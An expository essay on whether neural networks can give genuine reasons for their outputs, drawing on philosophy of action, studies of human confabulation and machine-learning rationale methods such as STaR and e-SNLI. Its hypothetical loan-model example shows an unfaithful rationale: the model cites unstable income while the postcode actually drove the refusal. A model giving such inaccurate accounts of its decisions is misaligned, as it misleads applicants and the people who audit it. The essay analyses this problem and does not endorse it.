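# Can neural networks justify their outputs by reasons, as people do?

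## Reasons, causes and rationales

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Networks now sort loan applications, read X-rays and answer questions, and developers often train them to output a statement of grounds with the answer, such as a few highlighted words from the input or a sentence that begins with "because". People also give grounds when they defend a decision. A loan officer who is asked why the bank refused an application can offer considerations that, if all goes well, both explain the refusal and show that it was right. Whether a network's statement can do both is a question for machine learning and for two branches of philosophy, the theory of action and the theory of knowledge. Researchers in these fields all use words like "reason" and "rationalise", but not always with the same meanings.

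### What a network computes

A network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function $f$ and passes the result to the next layer. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the unit outputs $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)$. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over millions or billions of examples, to lower a measure of error. Any rule the trained network follows, such as "refuse if earnings vary by more than a third", is implicit in its weights. Nobody wrote the rule down, so even the network's builders cannot simply look up the basis for a given output.

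A language model is a network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token, $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$. For "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. To produce text, the program appends a probable token, runs the network again on the longer sequence, and repeats. When a model refuses a request and says why, this procedure produces both the refusal and the stated reason.

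Developers first train a language model on trillions of words of text and code, then on examples of good responses and human rankings of its outputs. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring, from a model's initial training to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it can do. They call this the redescription fallacy. The training objective shapes the model but does not fully describe what it does. The training procedure alone therefore does not settle whether a model can reason or have reasons.

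In machine learning, a *prediction* is any answer, label or decision that a network outputs for an input, even if it isn't about the future. A *rationale* is what the network outputs or selects as the basis for its prediction, whether or not the prediction was actually based on it. An extractive rationale is a subset of the input's words, selected as sufficient for the prediction, and a free-text rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences. A *chain of thought* is intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought first, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Writing out steps lets a model solve problems that take too many sequential steps for a single pass through the network. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a chain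 of thought can influence the answer, while an explanation written after the answer cannot.

### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers commonly distinguish three kinds of reason. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or action, whether or not it motivates anyone. A *motivating reason* is a consideration on which an agent bases a belief or action. An *explanatory reason* is whatever explains why something happened.

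The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates normative and motivating reasons with a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason would still exist, but it would not be why she acted.

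The reason that explains an action can differ from the reason that motivates it. Othello kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Since she has not, there is no infidelity to count in favour of anything (and it is doubtful that infidelity could ever favour murder). Her supposed infidelity motivates him, since he broods on it. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing, but it does not motivate him, because he does not deliberate about his own beliefs.

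An explanatory reason need not involve anyone's thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* records a broad usage in which anything that forms part of an explanation counts as an explanatory reason. Rust can be the reason why a bridge fell, though the bridge had no motivating reasons. A comparison between people and machines needs this broad usage because the usage does not presuppose an agent.

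Normative reasons have weight, and other reasons can defeat them. A joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason not to. Philosophers disagree about what acting for a motivating reason requires, even for humans and animals. On most accounts the agent must at least believe the consideration, and on an influential view the agent must also take it to favour the action. Warren Quinn imagined someone who is simply disposed to turn on radios and sees nothing in favour of doing so. That person seems not to act for a reason, although something certainly causes the behaviour. Critics of the stronger requirement reply that animals and young children may act for reasons without being able to represent their actions as good.

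Some philosophers doubt that the word "reason" has several senses. *Explaining Reasons*, a paper on the semantics of the word, takes "explanation why" as its basic meaning and analyses a normative reason as an explanation of why acting would be good in some way. Even if that is right, the explanation of why it would be good to refuse a loan can differ from the explanation of why the bank refused it.

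### Having a good reason and using it

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* gives an example from the theory of knowledge similar to that of the corrupt minister. Two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, have followed the same trial closely and have the same good evidence that the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both have *propositional justification*, which means that their evidence supports the proposition. Only Miss Knowit has *doxastic justification*, which means that her belief, as she holds it, is justified. Miss Not's belief lacks what is usually called the basing relation to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines this as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds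 it.

Many epistemologists have held that a belief is justified (doxastic justification) if the person has good reasons for it (propositional justification) and bases it on those reasons. Turri argues that this view counts too many beliefs as justified. In one of his examples, a juror called Miss Improper knows about the motive, the earlier threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but she infers guilt from them only because she read in tea leaves that such facts make guilt likely. A defender of the usual view could answer that the tea leaves have become part of what she bases her belief on, and that they make it unjustified. To meet this reply, Turri adds Mr Lacy, who knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. He concludes from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win, but he uses a rule that permits any conclusion from any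 two premises, so it would also have let him conclude that the Spurs will lose.

Lacy's premises are impeccable and they cause his belief, but he is still not justified in holding it. This is a strong counterexample to the view that a belief is justified whenever good reasons cause it. It also raises the standard for machines, because evidence that a good reason caused an output would not show that the system used that reason well.

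### Three uses of "rationalisation"

Donald Davidson used "rationalise" in a neutral sense in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He took rationalising an action to mean explaining it by giving the agent's reason for doing it. The primary reason, as he called it, consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. On Davidson's account, the person has done one thing, which fits four descriptions. Wanting to turn on the light rationalises flipping the switch but not alerting the prowler, even though these are the same action. A reason therefore rationalises an action only under a description, and the description has to connect with something the agent saw in the action.

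Davidson claimed, controversially, that rationalisations are causal explanations. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many of his contemporaries thought reasons could not be causes of anything, so that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's argument depends on the word "because", since a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not because of that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone vacuums early in the morning, aware that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Both considerations favour vacuuming from that person's point of view, but perhaps the person acted on only one of them. We cannot identify which one by asking which favours vacuuming, because both do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of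 Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he held that only a causal account could distinguish a reason someone acts on from one they merely have.

This became the dominant view, but *Reasons and Causes (1969)* tried to restore the contrast between explanation by reasons and explanation by causes, while conceding that Davidson's arguments were "very telling". Davidson himself thought a causal link was not enough, because the attitudes have to cause the action "in the right way", which has proved hard to specify.

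In everyday speech, "rationalisation" is a critical term. People rationalise when they give reasons for a conclusion they had already reached on other grounds, and the unambiguous name for this is *post-hoc rationalisation*. The criticism is that the reasons, however good, played no part in reaching the conclusion. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020), however, defends the practice as a useful fiction.

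Machine-learning researchers use "rationalise" in a weaker sense. A network rationalises its prediction when it outputs a rationale for it, whether or not that rationale helped to produce the prediction. A sentence can therefore be a rationalisation in this sense but not in Davidson's.

### The loan case

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. One applicant's file includes a postcode and shows earnings that varied widely from month to month over three years. The model outputs "refuse", followed by "because the applicant's income is unstable". An engineer changes only the postcode and runs the file again, and the model outputs "grant". She then restores the postcode and replaces the earnings with a steady series of the same total, and the model outputs "refuse" again.

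The second rerun is needed because the first would also be consistent with a network that refuses only when an unstable income and a particular postcode occur together. In that network, the income would have helped cause the refusal. Here the network still refuses when the income is steady but stops refusing when the postcode is changed, so the unstable income was neither necessary nor sufficient for the refusal.

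The network's sentence is true as a claim about a normative reason but false as a claim about the explanatory reason. Irregular earnings make missed payments more likely, which counts against the loan, although something else in the file, such as a large deposit, might outweigh it. But an applicant who mistakes irregular earnings for the explanatory reason, finds a salaried job and reapplies from the same address will be refused again.

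The motivating reading is harder to assess. The sentence has the same form as one a loan officer would use to give her own reason. If the network has motivating reasons at all, the reruns are good evidence that income was not among them in this case, but they do not show that the postcode was. A postcode could affect the output much as a missed lunch might affect an officer's judgement, without serving as a consideration against the applicant. If the network has no motivating reasons, the sentence is worded as if it gave one but does not report any.

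Part of the difficulty lies in the word "because". Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, compares two things that a traveller named Mary might say: "I go to London because John is there" and "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired". The grammar is the same. With the sentence about neurons, Mary puts forward a hypothesis about the cause of her action. With the sentence about John, Freitag argues, she reports no such relation; she expresses a belief and displays that she grounds her intention in it. (Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez disagree about what her reason is. They take it to be John's being in London, not her believing it.)

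If Freitag is right, the network's "because" can be false in two ways. If we read it like the sentence about neurons, it is a hypothesis about the network's own workings, and the reruns refute it. If we read it like the sentence about John, it is true only if the network believes that the income is unstable and bases its decision on that belief. The reruns are evidence that the network doesn't base its decision on that belief, but they don't show whether it has the belief, or any beliefs.

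The refusal resembles the verdict of Turri's Miss Not, because a supporting consideration was available but the decision was not based on it. A human loan officer could likewise be swayed by the neighbourhood and sincerely cite income as the reason. The loan case alone therefore does not show a difference between networks and people.

The subject involves four questions, and the reruns directly test only the first, which is whether the stated reason produced the answer. In the loan case it did not, and researchers would call the rationale unfaithful. Suppose another network's refusals do follow the income record. The second question is whether the record produced the answer as a reason, as the evidence moved Miss Knowit, or merely as a cause, like whatever sets off Quinn's man with the radios. The third is whether the system is committed to the reason, so that it would treat the next applicant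 with the same record the same way, and withdraw the refusal if the record turned out to be wrong. The fourth is whether the system understands the reason, which seems to require some grasp of what an income is and why a lender should worry about an unsteady one.

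## How people justify decisions, and how accurate their reasons are

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether real people make the same mistake as the invented loan officer, who cites income when the neighbourhood swayed her. In some circumstances people do so quite reliably, but in others they report their reasons more accurately than most experts expect.

### Deliberating, justifying and arguing

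People give reasons in at least three situations. Before deciding on an application, a loan officer may weigh the applicant's income against the deposit, and the reasons she considers can still change the outcome. After deciding, she may write to the applicant to justify a refusal. The letter cannot affect how she reached the decision, although writing it might lead her to reconsider. If a colleague then says that the bank should have lent, she has to defend the refusal, and may choose the reasons most likely to convince him instead of those that led her to it.

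"His income is unstable" could come up in all three situations. While she deliberates, the sentence is only a claim about the applicant. In the letter, the applicant will read it as her actual reason for refusing, so it misleads him if she had a different one. Her colleague can assess the argument without knowing why she refused, because he only needs to know whether the income is unstable and how much that should count. In practice these activities overlap. People prepare a defence while they are still deciding, and their view of the evidence can shift to favour a verdict before they reach it.

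### Causes that people overlook

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

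In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did a word-association task in which they had to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such prompts, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never cited them as reasons for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it without memorising the pair.

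People also cite influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

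To explain these errors, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about their own reasons by judging which causes are plausible. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have only asked himself why people enjoy parties, and checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. On this theory, self-reports are right whenever the true cause is a plausible one, and an outsider who knows only the general situation should be right just as often.

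Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by asking participants to read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five facts about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. For intelligence, participants' average reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, but observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations for participants' reports were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and observers were about as inaccurate.

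Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than a report from an observer given a general description of the stimulus and the response. This is a good criterion even if their theory is wrong.

The evidence for the theory has weaknesses. Each correlation in the applicant study seems to rest on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, and we can't tell from averages whether a particular participant misjudged her own case. The researchers chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they admit they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

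Some people may also have taken "Why did you choose that pair?" as a request for a normative reason, and being on the right doesn't make a pair of stockings better. The fact that people denied the effect of position when asked about it directly is therefore better evidence than the fact that they didn't mention position unprompted.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Group averages are less of a problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

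Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including every switch that someone identified in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Participants were no better at noticing switches between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. The researchers named this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Of the people who missed every switch, 84% believed they would have noticed such a trick.

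Independent raters found no difference in length, detail, emotional engagement or confidence between the explanations on switched and unswitched trials. Participants questioned their own motives more often on switched trials, but still in only 5% of those reports. Some explanations cited a feature that could not have been a reason for the original choice because only the substituted face had it, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde. Others cited a feature of the face the participant had actually chosen, such as a smile, although the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn.

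Later researchers found the effect in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements, according to *People confabulate with high confidence*. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many people still miss the manipulation when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects.

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, that people usually make up their reasons. The experiment does not establish this, because the experimenters had deceived participants about what they had chosen. Perhaps people explain their preferences by looking at the photograph in their hand and describing what they like about it. This method would give the wrong reasons when the experimenters had switched the photographs, but it would often give the right ones on ordinary trials, since what people like about a face now is probably what they liked a few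 seconds ago.

A confident, detailed explanation can be entirely false about how someone made a decision, and its wording may not reveal the error. To find out whether a stated reason is accurate, researchers need independent evidence of how the person decided. This matters just as much for explanations given by machines.

### Reporting one's own weights

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) obtained such evidence for choices between options that differ in several respects. In two of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between hypothetical rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third study, participants chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

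The standard model of such choices assigns each home a value

$$V(A) = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_9a_9,$$

where $a_i$ is home $A$'s score on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. People often take shortcuts. They may decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or note only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Earlier researchers had assumed that everybody used the full formula. In these studies it best described only 40% of participants, so the earlier work had probably misjudged how well people knew their own methods.

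Morris and colleagues estimated each person's weights and method from their choices, then compared these with what the person reported afterwards. The correlation between estimated and reported weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on one attribute, which is easy to report. When such participants were excluded from all three studies, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People knew less about their methods. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with one in six expected by chance.

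The researchers then applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's criterion. They showed each observer all the choices of one earlier participant and paid the observer for accuracy in working out that participant's weights. The original participants did better, though they had received no such bonus. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers' at about 0.63 and 0.32.

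These results suggest that people know something about their own choices that an outsider cannot infer from watching them. They might know it by inference rather than introspection. Someone who remembers always hating small flats, for example, may infer that size must have mattered. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such inferences, but participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to the participant did no better than others. Both findings count against this explanation but do not rule it out.

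The results surprised decision scientists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 of them, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted higher. But their average prediction for the choice of method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Morris and colleagues asked about a different kind of influence from Nisbett and Wilson. They showed participants every attribute in a table, told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, and then asked how much each attribute had mattered. They did not ask whether an option's place on the screen had affected the choice. A person could accurately report how much size and traffic mattered and still be unaware of a bias towards the option on the right.

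The same could be true of the loan officer. She may know quite well how much weight she gives to income compared with savings, but be unaware that some postcodes make her judge both less favourably. Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to social choices, where people can have motives to remain ignorant of their biases or to hide them.

### What giving reasons is for

People readily give reasons for their decisions, accurate or not. Psychologists disagree about what purpose this serves. In 2001, Jonathan Haidt proposed that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, mostly to justify their judgements to others. On this account, the loan officer distrusts the applicant at once and then searches the file for reasons to support this. The reasons she finds can influence other people by changing their intuitions.

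Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber went further in 2011, arguing that human reasoning as a whole evolved for producing reasons that persuade others and evaluating the reasons others give. If so, the officer's reasoning is working properly when she thinks only of points on her own side, because she is acting as an advocate and can rely on her colleague to look for the weak points. On this theory, people who disagree should reason better by talking to each other than a person does thinking alone.

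For Cushman, whose defence of rationalisation as a useful fiction came up earlier, the main benefit goes to the person who rationalises. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Instincts, habits and social norms influence what people do, alongside reasoning from beliefs and desires.
2. Natural selection, reward and cultural selection have shaped these influences, so the behaviour they produce tends to be adaptive and carries information about the world.
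3. Reasoning works with beliefs and desires, so it cannot use this information while it remains locked in an instinct, a habit or a norm.
4. If people work out which beliefs and desires would have made their behaviour rational, and allow for what they already know, they will tend to arrive at true beliefs and useful desires.
5. People adopt the beliefs and desires that they construct in this way.

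Cushman concludes that rationalisation improves later reasoning on average, and that this is plausibly why the mind does it. For example, someone might recoil from a snake by instinct, without knowing that snakes can be venomous. She then asks herself why she recoiled and concludes that snakes are dangerous. Her explanation is false, since no belief about danger made her recoil, but it is still worth having because she can now warn a child.

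The fourth premise needs the most support, since many false beliefs would also make sense of the recoil. Cushman suggests that people approximate Bayesian inference. If $b$ is a candidate belief, $a$ the action and $s$ the situation, then

$$P(b \mid a, s) \propto P(a \mid b, s)\,P(b).$$

The belief that snakes bite and the belief that they shoot crossbows would explain recoiling from a snake equally well, so $P(a \mid b, s)$ is high for both. We can rule out the crossbow belief because its prior probability $P(b)$ is very low, since animals cannot use crossbows.

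To support the fifth premise, Cushman cites experiments in which choosing something changed how much people liked it. In one, researchers tricked participants into believing they had subliminally chosen between holidays in Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. In other experiments, people were more likely to choose an item again after choosing it once, so the first choice had changed more than how they described themselves.

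The journal published Cushman's article with a large set of commentaries, many of them critical. Some commentators doubted that rationalisation is as common as he supposes. Others held that it mainly protects people's reputations, or that it makes people more predictable to others without making their own beliefs more accurate. Cushman accepts that persuasion partly explains rationalisation and regards his own account as complementary. That is a fair reply to the point about reputation, but it does not establish how much of rationalisation his account explains.

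A more damaging objection in the commentaries is that Cushman overlooks the harms of rationalisation. His argument requires behaviour to contain information that the person's beliefs lack, but some of his own examples do not fit. People think a lottery ticket is more likely to win once they have bought it, although buying it tells them nothing about the draw. Norms can also carry misinformation. A loan officer who avoids lending in certain districts because her colleagues do may decide that people there are unreliable, and she will then apply this belief to cases that the original habit did not affect. Cushman claims only that rationalisation is beneficial on average, but nobody has measured whether it is.

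Even if he is right, his argument does not support the claim that people's stated reasons are accurate. He assumes that many of them are false accounts of what produced the behaviour, and that their value lies in the decisions people make later.

### The ideal and the actual standard

Someone who asks whether neural networks justify their outputs "as people do" might be comparing them with an ideal or with how people actually justify decisions. Under the ideal, a person has a good normative reason, properly bases the decision on it, and commits to applying the reason consistently and to withdrawing the decision if the facts turn out otherwise.

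A network is held to an ideal if its rationale must always identify what its decision was based on, and if no unmentioned factor, such as a postcode, may have determined the outcome. People fail both requirements, as the shoppers who judged the stockings did, so failing them does not distinguish networks from people.

In practice, people meet a lower standard, though not a trivial one. When they choose between options with clearly listed attributes, they can report how much weight they gave each attribute fairly accurately, and better than a well-informed observer can. It is reasonable to expect the same accuracy from a network's descriptions of its own decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) cites the work of Morris and colleagues as a human precedent for simply asking language models about the processes behind their outputs.

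Both standards include consistency and willingness to withdraw. People often apply a reason selectively, but other people notice and object. A loan officer who refuses one applicant for an unstable income can expect questions if she approves another with the same record. This mutual correction is part of how people justify decisions, so a network that nobody can challenge falls short of human practice even if its rationales are as accurate as a person's.

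Neither standard requires a complete account of what caused a decision. An officer can justify a refusal without describing her neurons, and a network's rationale does not have to list its weights. Fluency and confidence are weak evidence that an explanation meets either standard, since Johansson's participants were fluent and confident when they explained choices they had not made.

The right standard depends on why someone is asking. To find out whether networks differ from people, researchers should compare them with what people actually do. A bank deciding whether to use a network has grounds to demand more than its officers provide, because a hidden influence in one model can affect every application the bank receives.

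## How networks are made to produce rationales

Training a network to state its own reasons would require examples of those reasons, just as training it to predict requires examples with correct answers, but nobody can determine its reasons from its weights. Researchers have therefore rewarded things they can measure, such as how short a rationale is, how closely it resembles what people write, or whether a correct answer follows it.

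### Selecting words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided a network into two parts. A *generator* reads a whole text and selects some of its words as the rationale, and an *encoder* makes a prediction from those words alone. The training data contain texts and correct answers but no rationales, so the generator has to learn which words to select.

Let $z_t = 1$ if the generator selects the $t$-th word of a text $x$, and $z_t = 0$ otherwise. If $y$ is the correct answer and $\text{enc}(z, x)$ is the encoder's prediction, training minimises the expected value of

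$$\text{cost}(z, x, y) = \lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The squared error is the prediction loss. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises every selected word, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises breaks, which are the points where a run of selected words starts or stops.

The main experiment used beer reviews from a website where people rate a beer's appearance, smell and other qualities out of five stars. The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1. One reviewer, who gave a beer five stars for appearance, doubts that it is true to its style, praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and a brilliant finish, mentions limited carbonation, and ends with the aroma. The table gives the cost of four possible selections, using $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$, both among the settings Lei and colleagues tried.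 The predicted ratings are invented for illustration.

| Selection | Words | Breaks | Penalties | Predicted rating | Squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" | 6 | 2 | 0.0030 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 |
| "pleasant", "color", "brilliant" | 3 | 6 | 0.0045 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 |
| "a nice blend of caramel" | 5 | 2 | 0.0027 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0652 |
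| the whole review | 61 | 0 | 0.0183 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0184 |

The phrase about colour has the lowest loss. The three separate words are fewer but have more breaks between them, the phrase about caramel is a poor guide to the beer's appearance, and the whole review is too long. A 61-word review has more than two quintillion possible selections, so the program samples a few, computes their losses and makes those with lower losses more probable. Meanwhile, the encoder learns to predict from whatever the generator selects. Zheng, Booth and colleagues warn in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) that the generator can decide the verdict itself and pass it to the encoder through its choice of words.

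To test the rationales, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which annotators had marked what each sentence was about. When the network predicted ratings for appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A comparison network that gave each word an attention weight reached 81%, 88% and 65%, and an older kind of classifier did much worse. The new network selected no more than 14% of the text. In a related test, its predictions from a few words were nearly as accurate as those from full reviews.

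These results show that the generator found the right topic, but not that the selected words supported the rating. Even the word "with" counts as correct if it comes from a sentence about colour. People who like a beer's look also tend to like its taste, so the researchers had to train the network on reviews in which the two ratings diverged. Otherwise, praise for the taste could have helped to predict the rating for look. That praise would have been evidence of the rating but not a reason for it, and the cost function does not distinguish the two.

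The same method helped find similar questions on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Using about 12% of a question's words, the network scored 54.6 out of 100 on the test set. It scored 53.0 using the full body of the question and 60.0 using its title. Researchers are still developing the two-part design, for example in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025).

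A language model makes a new prediction for every word it writes, and each prediction may need its own rationale. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, looked for the smallest part of the preceding text that would lead the model to the same next word. If $S$ is a set of earlier positions, $y_S$ the words there and $y_t$ the word that the model predicted, the problem is

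$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{y'} \, p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t.$$

Checking every set of words would take too long, so their procedure starts with none, repeatedly adds whichever word most increases the probability of $y_t$, and stops when $y_t$ becomes the model's top prediction. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge on a Tuesday, it chose "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" as the rationale for the word "constitutionality".

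Language models normally learn from complete text, and they can behave oddly when words are missing. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, tended to predict another "the" when its only input was "the" in a position other than the first. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further on texts with random words removed. This training rewarded only accurate prediction, and the search afterwards produced the short rationales.

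In one test, the model had to complete a pair such as Japan and Tokyo after reading an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a dream. The rationales averaged 7.1 words, about half as long as those from the next best method. Only 43% of them avoided the irrelevant sentence entirely, but no other method exceeded 13%.

This approach shows that the loan case contains several predictions. The smallest sufficient context for the word "refuse" would probably include the postcode, and the one for "unstable" would probably include the monthly earnings. The model could have good grounds to write "unstable" even though the instability had no effect on the refusal.

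### Imitating people's explanations

Sentences can explain how selected words bear on a decision, which the words alone do not. In *Rationalization* (2017), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues defined *AI rationalisation* as explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They acknowledged that such an explanation need not reflect how the system decided. Like Nisbett and Wilson, they held that people sometimes make up plausible reasons when asked, and they noted that listeners accept these as giving some insight into the speaker's mind.

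Researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past cars and cross a river on logs. From 225 moves and the remarks that went with them, they wrote a grammar that could generate similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a network to translate a move, together with the states of the game before and after it, into such a sentence. The network played no part in choosing the move. Training rewarded sentences like those a human player would have said.

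Between 69% and 80% of the sentences fitted the situation according to the grammar's rules, compared with at most 20% when the researchers always used the most common rule. Another 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. One robot gave these rationalisations, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the first, and one participant felt able to "get into" its mind.

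That participant was mistaken, since the sentences came from a network that had learned what human players say. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the general danger that people who see the steps of a model's decision process naturally read intentions into them that may not match what the model does. A reader's satisfaction with a rationale is evidence of its *plausibility*, or how convincing it is, but a plausible rationale need not be faithful.

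In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations on a far larger scale, for the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. More than 6,000 workers received pairs of sentences with the correct label, highlighted the important words and wrote an explanation using them. For example, one worker explained that a man leaning over a pickup truck is touching it because leaning over it implies touching, though that implication is debatable.

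The researchers used these explanations to build two kinds of system. In the label-first system, a classifier chose a label and another component then wrote an explanation for it. This system labelled 84.0% of pairs correctly, the same as a classifier that gave no explanations. But the researchers read its explanations for the first 100 test pairs and, where the label was correct, judged only 35% of the explanations to be correct. In the explanation-first system, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Its best version labelled 81.7% of pairs correctly, and 64% of its explanations were correct.

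Camburu and colleagues concluded that we can be more confident that the explanation-first system is right for the right reasons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the label-first system for accurate labels, not good explanations. Their conclusion is also weaker because a network that read only the human explanations, without the sentences they were about, recovered 97% of the labels. The wording of an explanation often reveals the label. For example, "doesn't mean" suggests that neither entailment nor contradiction holds. The labelling network could have used such clues without using the argument.

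Still, correct explanations were harder to produce by shortcuts than correct labels. Networks given only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

The workers received the label at the start, so they explained why it was correct, not what had led them to choose it. They gave normative reasons, and a network that imitates them learns to give normative reasons too. Its explanation might also give the explanatory reason for its own label, but imitation does not ensure this. Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, likewise gave their models correct answers about images to justify. On questions that required common sense, people judged that the best model's rationale supported the answer 61% of the time, compared with 87% for human rationales.

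### Rewarding correct answers

Human explanations are expensive to collect. For multiple-choice questions about everyday life, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, needed only ten worked examples and a large set of questions with correct answers. Their method has five steps:

1. The model sees the worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. The program keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
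3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the correct answer as a hint. The model writes a new rationale, which the program keeps if it ends in that answer.
4. The program removes the hints and trains the original model on all the rationales it has kept.
5. The newly trained model starts again from the first step, until accuracy stops improving.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step "rationalization", and it is post-hoc rationalisation in the ordinary sense. The model then learns from these hinted rationales as if it had reached the answer without help. But the final model learned from hinted rationales for only 8.5% of the training questions, and from unaided ones for another 78.2%.

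The researchers used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. It answered 36.6% of the questions correctly after seeing only the worked examples, and 60.0% after training on answers without rationales. With their method, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a model thirty times larger. On school mathematics problems, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

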